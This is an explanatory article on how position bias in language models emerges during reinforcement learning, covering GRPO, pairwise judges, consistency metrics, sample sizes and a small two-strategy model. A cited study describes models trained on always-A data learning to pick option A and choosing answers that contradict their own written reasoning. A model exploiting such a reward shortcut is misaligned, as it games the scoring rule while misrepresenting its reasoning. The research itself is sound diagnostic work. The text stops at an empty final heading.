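# How position bias emerges during reinforcement learning of language models

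## What position bias is and what reinforcement learning does to a model

A language model has a position bias when an option's place in the prompt affects whether the model picks it, regardless of what the option contains. On multiple-choice tests, a model may favor the first or last answer. In automated grading, a model comparing two texts may favor the one it read first. Reinforcement learning follows pretraining, the long first stage of training in which the model learns to predict text. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. This process can create a position bias, or enlarge or shrink an existing one. Researchers can find when the bias changed by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

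When asked "What is 17 × 6?" with the options A. 96, B. 102, C. 106 and D. 112, a model that can multiply answers B. If the options are rotated by one place, to A. 112, B. 96, C. 102 and D. 106, it should answer C. Over all four rotations, it should choose each letter once. A model with a total bias towards the first place answers A every time, so it gives four different numbers as the product and scores one in four, the same as random guessing. For this reason, Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, count an answer as changed only when the chosen content changes, regardless of its letter.

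Real models are usually less extreme, though the effect on a score can still be large. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) drew 1,000 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, with 250 correct answers at each letter. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Its accuracy on all of MMLU rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when they moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved every correct answer to D.

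The second example is a pairwise judge, a model that reads two responses to the same request and decides which is better. Suppose it reads response X, then response Y, and picks X. If the order is swapped, an unbiased judge still picks X, but a judge that favours the first position may switch to Y. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran 15 judge models through more than 150,000 evaluations and found that the bias varied a good deal by judge and by task, and depended strongly on the gap in quality between the responses. Ok and colleagues similarly found that the multiple-choice answers that change with the order are mostly those where the model's two leading options are close in probability, so position seems to act partly as a tie-breaker.

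### Place and label

Label bias is the tendency to choose an option because of its identifier, wherever it appears in the list. In the usual format, the first option is also labeled A, so a preference for the first position looks the same as a preference for the letter. *PageRecall* (2026) gives an example from a system that answers questions from scientific literature. Over 50 questions, the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. D was also the last option, and counts from a single ordering can't show whether the system preferred the letter or the position. Shuffling the option texts under fixed letters exposes the combined preference but doesn't separate the two either.

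Zheng and colleagues tried to separate label bias from position bias by shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option, and by removing the letters. They grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer and measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups, in percentage points. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 in the normal format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. They concluded that label bias, which they call token bias, was a main cause, although some other models, including LLaMA-30B, still had a pronounced bias without letters. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the shuffling test and judged it inconclusive because the change varied widely between models.

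A more recent test suggests the opposite. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave models the options from a Ukrainian examination for judges but hid the question, which makes habitual choices easier to see. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters as labels, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. If the model were avoiding the letter A, this rate should have changed with the labels. How often it picked the last option did depend on the labels, ranging from 31.0% to 47.7%. This is one preprint on one exam, and the balance between the effects of position and label probably differs between models.

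When option A always comes first in a training experiment, we can't tell from a rising share of A answers whether the model has learned to favor the letter, the position or both. The same is true for a judge that always sees the first response labeled "A".

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, uses "primacy bias" to mean a model's over-reliance on what it learned early, mainly in pretraining. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses "position bias" to mean that a student model learning from a teacher's predictions gains more from the early tokens of a response than from the late ones. Both effects differ from a bias caused by the order of options.

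### The preference a model starts with

Models bring positional preferences into reinforcement learning. LLaMA-30B, with its lean towards A, was a pretrained model that had never been through that stage.

The model's architecture may partly explain position bias. Most current language models use causal attention, which means the network builds its representation of a token (a word or piece of a word) from only that token and the ones before it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the effect of stacking many such layers. In the first layer, a late token draws on the early tokens directly. In the second, it also draws on tokens that have already absorbed the early ones, so the early tokens reach it by two routes, and each further layer adds more. The paper proves that in the limit of infinite depth, every token's context comes entirely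 from the first token in the sequence. Positional encodings, which give the network information about order and distance, can counteract this by weakening attention between distant tokens. For one simple encoding with decay strength m, the most influential token in a network of t layers is about t/(e^m − 1) places back. With m = 0.5, that is roughly 3 places for two layers and 12 for eight.

Wu and colleagues tested this on small networks built only from attention layers and a classifier, which read eight labelled items and had to retrieve the right label. Networks trained on data with no positional pattern still favoured early items, and deeper networks did so more strongly. When the answers in the training data were at the first or last position, networks with positional encodings learned to favour both ends, so training data can add a positional bias too. The theory concerns the start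 of the whole sequence, and a real prompt usually starts with an instruction or a question, well before option A. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect some bias towards early text, but doesn't predict which option a given model will over-pick.

The direction of the bias differs between models. In *Position of Uncertainty*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) placed a relevant passage among irrelevant ones and found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct favoured late positions, contrary to the early-token account. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) asked judges to score texts by choosing from a list of five scores, each with a description, and rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. The table shows some of their results on a set of news summaries alongside shares from Ovcharov's hidden-question test.

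| Model | Task | First option | Last option | Even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Exam options, question hidden (Ovcharov) | 92% | 1% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same | 8% | 42% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 | Same | 24% | 22% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Choice of score (Xu and colleagues) | 27.8% | 16.8% | 20% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Same | 11.5% | 31.4% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Same | 20.3% | 21.1% | 20% |

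Capability may account for some of this. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) studied models that pick among candidate answers to questions about videos. The weaker models tended to choose earlier options, but models above a certain level of ability did not. Even the strongest models in that study chose the last option too rarely, whereas Sonnet 4.6 in the table chooses it far too often, so no single rule covers both results.

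Measuring how a training run changes position bias requires testing the model before the first update. A checkpoint that answers A 30% of the time is choosing A more often than before if the model started at 10%, but less often if it started at 90%. The starting preference also doesn't determine the outcome. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) produced strong preferences for option A that were not simply those of the base models.

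### The training loop

One step of reinforcement learning starts with a prompt, such as a four-option question. The current model writes several answers, which differ because the program samples each word at random from the model's probabilities. A scoring rule gives each answer a reward, often 1 if the final choice matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm uses these rewards to update the weights, and the updated model answers the next prompts. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, which researchers can load later and test with the options in any number of orders, without training it further.

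The algorithm in most of the work on position bias is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. The comparison yields a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. The update makes the words of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If six of the eight were correct, each correct answer would get only about +0.58, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers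 are rare. If all eight earn the same reward, the formula divides zero by zero. *OR Else* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to add a small constant to the denominator. Every advantage is then zero, and the question contributes nothing to the advantage-driven update. Conventions for the standard deviation also differ, and dividing by seven instead of eight when computing it changes +1.73 to +1.62.

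GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model. The objective compares the new probability of an answer with its probability when the model wrote it, and stops rewarding further movement once the ratio leaves a set range. In *J4R* (2025), which trains a pairwise judge with a variant of GRPO, the range is 20% either way. Many implementations also penalize the model for drifting far from a reference copy.

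With a reward of this kind, the advantage applies to the whole answer. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that when judges are trained this way, every token receives the same credit, whether it is part of decisive reasoning or filler. A correct "A" therefore gets the same reward whether the model worked out the product or picked the first option from habit.

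### Two settings, and judges that supply the reward

Researchers have tracked position bias during reinforcement learning in two settings, one of which is answering multiple-choice questions. Mishra and colleagues turned grade-school math problems into four-option questions and trained models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on them. In one version of the data, the correct answer was always option A. The reward depended on the chosen option and the format of the answer, not on the reasoning.

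The other setting is the pairwise judge. Each training example holds a request, two responses and a label for the better one, and the reward is 1 when the verdict matches the label. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes this loop for a judge that predicts which of two research ideas will have more impact. The position of the better response corresponds to the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, but an even split is 50% instead of 25%. Judges often start out biased. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) reports that models built from pretrained weights to compare responses often favour one position significantly. Reinforcement learning doesn't always remove the bias, even with measures against it. The best pairwise judge in *J1* (2025) was trained with such measures and still gave inconsistent verdicts in up to 20% of cases.

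A judge's bias matters more when its verdicts serve as the reward for training another model, because the reward then mixes quality with input order. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) warns of this failure in judges of images. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer might compare each of four equally good answers with the same reference answer. If two of the four are shown first, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. GRPO then pushes the model towards two answers and away from the other two only because of their random order. If the program always puts the trained model's answer first, all four win and all advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing even though the logged win rate is perfect.

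Actual judges are less lopsided, but order can still change which candidate wins. Xu and colleagues found that changing only the order of the score descriptions changed the top-ranked candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts. A common precaution is to judge every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) does this and counts contradictory verdicts as a tie, which requires a second call to the judge for each pair. The judge that always picks the first response would then return only ties, so the order would not affect the reward, but the model being trained would have nothing to learn from.

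## Measuring accuracy and consistency at each checkpoint

A model can have a strong position bias and an ordinary-looking accuracy. The system in *PageRecall* that chose D on 22 of 50 questions scored 84%, a figure that gave no hint of the problem. Following a bias through a training run therefore takes several measurements, repeated on the same items at every checkpoint:

- Order-averaged accuracy is the share of correct choices when every item appears in all the tested orders.
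- Consistency is the share of items on which the model picks the same content in every tested order.
- Consistent accuracy is the share of items that the model answers correctly in every tested order.
- First-choice rate is the share of a pairwise judge's verdicts that go to the response shown first. If every pair appears in both orders, 50% is neutral.
- Option-A rate is the share of answers that select option A. On four-option questions with evenly shuffled answers, an unbiased model should be near 25%.

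### Four outcomes for a swapped pair

Suppose a judge reads each pair of responses in both orders and must choose a winner each time. Each pair then has four possible outcomes: the judge picks the better response both times, the worse response both times, the first response both times, or the second response both times. Call the shares of pairs with these outcomes R (always right), W (always wrong), F (always first) and S (always second).

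On an always-first pair, the judge is right when the better response comes first and wrong after the swap, so the pair earns half credit. The same goes for an always-second pair. Accuracy over both orders is then R + (F + S)/2. Consistent accuracy is R and consistency is R + W, which makes F + S equal to 1 minus consistency. Substituting gives

accuracy = consistent accuracy + (1 − consistency)/2

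The first-choice rate follows from the same four shares. A consistent pair gives one of its two verdicts to the first position, an always-first pair gives both and an always-second pair gives neither, so

first-choice rate = 1/2 + (F − S)/2

Here is an invented example with 100 pairs at two checkpoints.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 50 | 44 |
| Always wrong | 10 | 4 |
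| Always first | 32 | 50 |
| Always second | 8 | 2 |
| Order-averaged accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Consistency | 60% | 48% |
| Consistent accuracy | 50% | 44% |
| First-choice rate | 62% | 74% |
| Accuracy with the better response always first | 82% | 94% |
| Accuracy with the better response always second | 58% | 46% |

Accuracy stays at 70% because the judge is right in both orders on six fewer pairs but gets half credit on twelve more pairs where its verdict changes when the order is swapped. A researcher who logged only accuracy would conclude that the judge had not changed between the two checkpoints. Testing in a single fixed order would be more misleading, because the judge would seem to improve by 12 points if the better response always came first and to decline by 12 if it always came second.

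The gap between those last two rows is F − S, which is twice the distance of the first-choice rate from 50%. *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) used this gap to measure bias in models that compare speech recordings. The gap averaged 29.4 points in favor of the second recording for SpeechJudge-7B, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B favored the first on all five qualities tested.

Jeon and colleagues also let their judges declare a tie, in which case the accuracy identity no longer holds. A judge that picks the worse response in one order and declares a tie in the other is inconsistent but gets no half credit, so the formula overstates its accuracy. Answers that the scoring program can't read cause the same problem. The test set also included pairs for which "tie" was the correct answer. These pairs add roughly the same amount to both accuracies, which dilutes the gap between them.

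### Telling noise from bias

A judge can reverse its verdict without being biased, because random sampling can produce different verdicts even on an identical prompt. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compares two idealized judges to work out how much reversal this noise could cause.

A judge with no position bias can still pick different winners when the order of the two responses is swapped. If it picks the better response with probability p in each order, independently, it will be right in one order and wrong in the other on 2p(1 − p) of pairs. That is 18% of pairs when p is 0.9 and 42% when p is 0.7, and it can't exceed 50%.

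The other judge ignores content and picks the first response with probability q. When it sees a pair in both orders, it names different winners if it picks the same position twice, which happens on q² + (1 − q)² of pairs. This rate is lowest at 50%, when q is 0.5, and rises to 58% when q is 0.7 and 82% when q is 0.9.

Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 verdicts from judges in four model families, with every pair shown in both orders. The verdict reversed on 55.4% of pairs. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma 2 and 53.4% for Yi 1.5, both too high for the noise-only judge. If these models had followed position alone, q would be about 0.88 and 0.63. The reversal rate is the same for q and 1 − q, so the direction of the bias has to come from the first-choice rate, which was 77.8% over the whole panel. Llama 3.1 reversed on 47.3% of pairs and Qwen 2.5 on 42.1%, which could come from noise, a milder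 bias or both.

In some of these cases, the direction of the reversals can distinguish bias from noise. A noise-only judge produces always-first and always-second pairs equally often, each with probability p(1 − p). At checkpoint 1 in the example, 40% of pairs reverse, which noise could explain, but 32 of the 40 reversals favor the first position. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about twice in 10,000 tries. So the judge is already biased at checkpoint 1, before its reversal rate crosses 50%.

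Repeating an identical prompt also measures noise directly. Shi and colleagues gave judges the same prompt three times and recorded how often the most common answer came up, which they call repetition stability. If swapping the responses reverses 40% of verdicts and repeating the prompt changes 38%, order has little effect, but if repeating changes only 5%, order has a large one. The repeats need the same sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) as the swap test, because with no randomness nearly every repeat will agree. This control is particularly useful during reinforcement learning because, if training makes a judge's output less random, consistency can rise with no change in positional preference.

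Shi and colleagues also report a preference-fairness score that runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first response to +1 for one that always picks the second. They count the inconsistent pairs in each direction, multiply each count by its share of all inconsistent pairs, subtract one product from the other and rescale the result. With two options, the difference between the products equals the difference between the counts, so the score gives the same information as the first-choice rate.

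A judge can have a neutral first-choice rate and still be inconsistent. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) shows formally that a model whose choices never depend on order has no overall preference for a position, but that the converse is false. If a judge always chose the first response on 20 of 100 pairs, always chose the second on another 20, and was consistent on the rest, its first-choice rate would be exactly 50% but its consistency only 60%. The cause might be noise, or the judge might favor the first response on coding questions and the second on essays. Shi and colleagues found that the same judge can prefer different positions on different tasks, so it makes sense to compute the rate separately for each task.

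### An offset that rose and fell during training

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) gives an example of a bias distorting a training curve, though in supervised training rather than reinforcement learning. A small network learned to use the internal activations of a language model with fixed weights to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. It trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, with the replies in random order.

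An earlier version of the paper tested the network with the preferred reply always first. Accuracy rose from 83.3% after one epoch to 95.2% after two, then fell to 62.4% by the fifth. Kirin at first thought the learning-rate schedule had happened to halt learning when accuracy was highest. He withdrew that explanation after retesting the saved checkpoints on 8,552 pairs in both orders.

The network outputs a score, and a positive score means that it picks the first reply. Write s(c, r) for the score when the chosen reply comes before the rejected one, and s(r, c) for the score after the swap. Each pair of scores splits into two parts:

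content part = [s(c, r) − s(r, c)]/2

order part = [s(c, r) + s(r, c)]/2

For instance, if the scores are +2.0 and +0.6, the content part is 0.7 and the order part is 1.3. The network picks the first reply both times, but its score is higher when the preferred reply is first, so the content part still favors the preferred reply. Kirin calls the share of pairs with a positive content part the order-independent accuracy, and calls the average order part the order offset.

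| Epoch | Accuracy as first reported, preferred reply first | Order-averaged accuracy | Order-independent accuracy | Order offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 61.4% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 95.2% | 57.1% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 61.1% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.2% | 65.1% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 62.4% | 65.1% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

After the first epoch, the network's ability to read preference barely changed, but its offset rose and fell. At epoch 2 the network picked the first reply in both orders on 75.8% of pairs, and swapping the replies cut its accuracy from 94.9% to 19.2%. Order-averaged accuracy, which is the accuracy a user would get from single readings in random order, was lowest at this epoch because a large offset overrides the content on many pairs. Order-independent accuracy is calculated after combining the two orders, which removes the offset, so it measures how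 well the scores reflect preference.

In the original version, Kirin checked for order effects by comparing the scores from the two orders on a sample of 100 pairs. When one score was high, the other tended to be low, with a correlation of −0.94. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation, so this check could not have detected the offset.

This single training run of one small network shows that a large bias can appear and disappear between saved checkpoints, even with the order randomized in training. It isn't evidence about how reward affects position bias. The same split should work for a language-model judge if the score is the log-odds of choosing the first response over the second. Since log-odds can shift before any verdict flips, they might reveal a growing bias earlier than consistency does. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, though, the log-odds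 depend on which reasoning it sampled.

### Questions with more than two options

On four-option questions, a researcher can put the correct answer at A every time, then at B, C and D, and compare the four accuracies. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) does this on MMLU and measures the bias as the largest difference in accuracy between positions. Averaging the four accuracies gives a form of order-averaged accuracy.

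Ovcharov points out that if a model's choices don't depend on what the options say, its accuracy when the correct answer is at A equals how often it picks A. The same holds for the other letters, so the four accuracies add up to 1. For example, a model that always answers A scores 100% when the correct answer is at A and 0% when it is at B, C or D. A perfect model scores 100% at every position, so its accuracies add up to 4. In Ovcharov's hidden-question test, the Nova Pro model had a positional preference, but its accuracies added up to 1.085, an average of 27.1%, which he could not distinguish from guessing.

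The option-A rate also limits accuracy. If the correct answers are evenly spread, A is right on only 25% of questions. A model that answers A on a share a of them, where a is at least 25%, can therefore score at most 25% + (1 − a). In the experiments of Mishra and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B finished training on always-A data with an option-A rate of 94% on a shuffled test, which caps its accuracy at about 31%. Its measured accuracy was also 31%, so it must have been right almost every time it chose another letter.

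The chosen letter alone doesn't show whether the model had worked out the answer before choosing A. Mishra and colleagues therefore measured reasoning-answer decoupling, the share of items where the written reasoning reaches the correct answer but the model selects another option. They scored it in two ways, with a program that compares the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer and with a language model that reads the reasoning. The two methods can disagree widely. For Gemma 3 1B trained on shuffled answers, with no shortcut to learn, the program found decoupling on 5.7% of items and the language model on 31.1%. A decoupling rate from a biased run can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the rate from a control run scored by the same method.

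Metrics with the same name can differ between papers. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests four-option questions in all 24 orders. For these questions, it defines consistency as the share of orders that yield the most common choice, and consistent accuracy as whether that choice is correct. A model that picks the right answer in 13 orders and the same wrong answer in 11 scores 54% on consistency and 100% on consistent accuracy. Under the strict definitions, it would score zero on both. A model that always picks the first option would still score 25% on consistency. The identity derived for pairs doesn't apply to these majority-based figures, and they aren't directly comparable with the strict ones.

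### Testing the letter and the position separately

To separate label bias from position bias in pairwise judges, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues ran two tests besides the ordinary swap. One changes the labels but leaves the responses in place, and the other changes the order of the responses but keeps each one's label. The table shows how two totally biased judges would choose between responses X and Y.

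| Prompt | Judge that always picks the first response | Judge that always picks label A |
|---|---|---|
| Original: A is X, then B is Y | X | X |
| Labels changed: B is X, then A is Y | X | Y |
| Order changed: B is Y, then A is X | Y | X |
| Both changed: A is Y, then B is X | Y | Y |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was tested after training with PA-GRPO, a form of GRPO that rewards making the same choice in every order. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons for judges, its consistency was 79.0% when only the labels changed and 45.5% when only the order changed. Its choice therefore reversed on 54.5% of pairs in the order test, which is above the 50% ceiling for independent noise. Noise alone could explain the 21% reversal rate in the label test.

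Order had the larger effect on six of the seven benchmarks, though some differences were small. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, consistency was 95.6% in the label test and 91.9% in the order test. On PreferenceBench, the label had the larger effect, with consistency at 62.8% in the label test and 66.9% in the order test. When both changed together on PreferenceBench, as they had in training, consistency was 87.2%. A checkpoint can evidently handle the swap it trained on much better than either change alone, so an ordinary swap test may overstate how far training has removed the bias. These results come from a finished model, so they don't show when either bias emerged.

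High consistency in one of these tests can also be misleading. The always-first judge in the table gives the same answer in both label prompts, so it would score 100% in the label test. Measuring accuracy helps to catch this, because that judge would be right only 50% of the time on a set where the better response comes first half the time.

The accuracy identity is a useful check on such tables. In the label test on JudgeBench, consistent accuracy was 45.8%, and adding half of the 21.0% that reversed gives 56.3%, which matches the reported accuracy. The identity also matches the reported accuracy in the order test. When both labels and order changed, the identity gives 53.3%, but the reported accuracy is 57.1%. Counting unreadable answers as wrong can't explain this gap, because it would push the reported figure below the identity. The three metrics in that row probably don't cover the same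 set of answers.

### When accuracy is too high to see a bias

Reinforcement learning usually aims to raise accuracy, and high accuracy limits how inconsistent a model can be. A reversed pair earns half credit, so the share of reversed pairs can't exceed twice the error rate. At 70% accuracy, up to 60% of pairs could reverse, but at 98%, at most 4% could, or about five pairs in a test set of 135. Consistency may therefore rise during training because the model gets better at the task, even if its position preference on hard items stays the same.

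In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) tested four commercial models on five MMLU subjects, running every order of the options for each question, for a total of 24,000 calls. Position bias was statistically detectable only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range there were too few errors to analyze, and he argues that a null result there means the bias could not be measured, not that the model is unbiased. Below it, the model's general difficulty with the task obscured the bias. The exact limits probably depend on the number of questions and the statistical test, and they come from finished models. But a training run could easily pass through the whole range.

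Using harder items can reduce the ceiling effect. Since order matters most when two responses are close in quality, a fixed set of closely matched pairs should stay informative for longer as the model improves. Ovcharov's method of hiding the question goes further by removing most of the content that could override a habit of favoring one position, but a model might behave differently on a question it can't read than on one it finds hard.

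*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares each model's accuracy on the original questions and on a shuffled copy with McNemar's test, which counts only the items whose result changed. This comparison alone can miss even a total bias, because a model that always picks A gets the same low score on both versions if the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters in each. The paper also compares the distribution of chosen letters with an even split, which would reveal this bias. Finally, it tests whether the accuracies are equivalent to within two percentage points, a stricter standard than failing to find a difference.

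### How many items a checkpoint test needs

Mishra and colleagues tested their checkpoints on 135 shuffled math questions and 50 MMLU questions. For a proportion θ measured on N independent items, the usual standard error is √(θ(1 − θ)/N). At an option-A rate of 25%, that is 3.7 percentage points for 135 questions and 6.1 for 50.

The usual 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that this works badly on small test sets. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When the observed rate is 0% or 100%, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is a problem because a biased model may choose A on every question. They recommend the Wilson interval, which has a nonzero width even then, or a Bayesian equivalent. If a model answers A on all 50 questions,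 the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

The intervals are wide for less extreme results. With 34 A answers out of 135, the Wilson interval runs from 19% to 33%. With 17 out of 50, or 34%, it runs from 22% to 48%, which is still compatible with no preference for A. Either test set is large enough to reveal a collapse into always choosing A, but the smaller one would miss most mild biases. Measuring a rate near 25% to within three points takes about 800 questions in a single order.

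Testing the same items in several orders reduces the standard error of the first-choice rate. A consistent pair contributes exactly one first-position verdict out of two, so only the reversed pairs add uncertainty to the rate. At checkpoint 1 in the earlier example, the standard error on 100 pairs is 2.9 points with both orders and would be 4.9 with one order chosen at random. An analysis should treat the two verdicts on a pair as one item because they are related, and counting 200 verdicts as independent observations would give the wrong error bar.

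Comparisons between checkpoints should also be paired, which means looking at how each item changed. In the example, consistency fell by 12 points. If the checkpoints are treated as two separate samples of 100 items, that difference has a standard error of about 7 points and could be chance. If 12 items became inconsistent and none became consistent, the paired standard error is only about 3 points, and the drop is clear. If 30 became inconsistent and 18 became consistent, the paired standard error is again about 7 points. The summary percentages are the same in both cases, so researchers need to save the individual verdicts.

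None of these intervals covers variation between training runs or between neighboring checkpoints. Rounding during the test can also change results. When Kirin reran one evaluation with the same settings, the verdict flipped on 311 of 8,552 pairs and accuracy moved by 0.55 points, possibly because the rounding depended on how the program grouped the inputs. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 pretraining checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) dropped some two-answer benchmarks because models tended to swing between predicting the more common answer and the less common one.

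Both findings come from pretraining, and fluctuations during reinforcement learning may be larger or smaller. But a pairwise verdict is also a choice between two answers, so a jump in the first-choice rate at a single checkpoint could be a similar fluctuation. Heineman and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging results over neighboring checkpoints. In a study of position bias, however, averaging also makes it harder to identify the step at which a lasting change began.

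## How reward updates strengthen or weaken a positional preference

A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model worked it out or chose it out of positional habit. The habit therefore grows if the answers it produces are right more often than the model's other answers, and shrinks if they are right less often. A small mathematical model illustrates how fast this could happen, though its numbers are invented and not fitted to a real training run.

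### A model with two strategies

Suppose the policy (the model being trained) answers a four-option question in one of two ways. With probability x, it uses a position rule and picks option A regardless of the options' content. Otherwise, it uses a content rule and picks the option its reasoning supports. The average reward is r₁ for the position rule and r₂ for the content rule, and D = r₁ − r₂.

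Language models turn internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If the two strategies have scores u and v, softmax gives x = eᵘ/(eᵘ + eᵛ), which depends only on u − v. The average reward is J = x r₁ + (1 − x) r₂. Exact policy gradient moves each score at a speed equal to its effect on J:

du/dt = x(r₁ − J) = D x(1 − x)

dv/dt = (1 − x)(r₂ − J) = −D x(1 − x)

So the gap u − v grows at a rate of 2D x(1 − x). A small change in the gap changes x by x(1 − x) times as much, which gives

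dx/dt = 2D x²(1 − x)²

The factor x(1 − x) enters twice. A strategy that the policy rarely tries produces few rewarded samples, and a probability near 0 or 1 barely moves when the scores change. Separating the variables and integrating gives the time from a starting value x₀ to a later value x₁:

time = [F(x₁) − F(x₀)]/(2D), with F(x) = 2 ln(x/(1 − x)) − 1/x + 1/(1 − x)

If the correct answer is always A, the position rule is always right. If the content rule is right 80% of the time, then D = 0.2. We count a bias as established once x reaches 0.75. F is about 4.86 at x = 0.75, −13.28 at 0.1 and −3.60 at 0.3, so a policy that starts at 0.1 takes about 45 time units to reach the threshold, and one that starts at 0.3 takes about 21. The size of a time unit depends on the learning rate, so only the ratios between times are meaningful.

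| Starting x | Option-A rate on a shuffled test | Time to x = 0.75, content 80% right (D = 0.2) | Time to x = 0.75, content 60% right (D = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25.8% | 283 | 141 |
| 0.05 | 28.8% | 74 | 37 |
| 0.10 | 32.5% | 45 | 23 |
| 0.30 | 47.5% | 21 | 11 |

The values in the second column hold if the content rule selects each letter equally often. The option-A rates in the first two rows differ by only three points, a gap that could easily go undetected in a test of 135 questions. Yet one policy takes almost four times as long as the other to reach the threshold.

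In the model, x grows slowly at first and then quickly. Starting from 0.1, it takes 21 units to reach 0.25 and only 24 more to reach 0.75. It grows almost eight times as fast at 0.5 as at 0.1. The fast rise comes earlier if the starting bias is larger or the content skill is weaker. As x grows, the training reward improves from 82% to 95%, while accuracy on a shuffled test drops from about 75% to 39%.

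Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze the same kind of model with any number of fixed strategies. They prove that the probability of every strategy with less than the highest average reward falls towards zero. They also used supervised training to build such a mixture in a language model, Gemma 3 1B, which learned to answer as "Alice" or "Bob" with about equal probability. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt carried one tag and refused when it carried another, and Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on Alice's tag alone, the model answered as Alice nearly every time. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on that tag and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions with the other tag. So reward can switch a model between strategies it already has, at least when researchers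 have trained those strategies into it.

Sampling temperature also affects when a bias appears to emerge. They measured accuracy at temperature 0, where the model always produces its most likely output, and noticed that this seemed to magnify small imbalances between the strategies. In the two-strategy model, a test at temperature 0 would show no position-following until x passed 0.5, and only position-following after that. A jump in measured bias between two checkpoints could therefore come partly from testing at temperature 0.

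### Where the correct answers stand

More generally, the position rule has an average reward of f, the share of training questions whose correct answer is at the favored place. If the content rule is right with probability a, then D = f − a, and the bias grows only while f exceeds a. If half the correct answers are at A, a policy with 40% content accuracy would drift towards A and one with 80% would drift away from it. If every correct answer is at A, f is 1, so the position rule has the higher average reward if the content rule makes any errors.

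Spreading the correct answers evenly across k options reduces f to 1/k. With four options and 80% content accuracy, D is −0.55. A bias of x = 0.3 falls to 0.1 in about 9 units, but going from 0.1 to 0.05 takes about 10 more, and going from 0.05 to 0.01 takes about 76. Balanced data would therefore remove most of a large bias fairly quickly, but a small bias would persist for a long time because the policy seldom produces the answers that would be penalized.

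Balancing the positions of correct answers corrects a pairwise judge less strongly. Always picking the first response is right 50% of the time, so a judge with the same 80% content accuracy has D = −0.3 and needs about 16 units to go from 0.3 to 0.1.

A nearly total bias is also slow to correct. With D = −0.55, the probability of choosing the favored position takes 12 units of training time to fall from 0.9 to 0.5, but 98 to fall from 0.99 to 0.5. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different shortcut, in which models answer questions about videos without relying on what the video shows. A penalty suppressed the shortcut when it was applied before the shortcut emerged, but worked much less well when applied later.

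### Random drift on very hard questions

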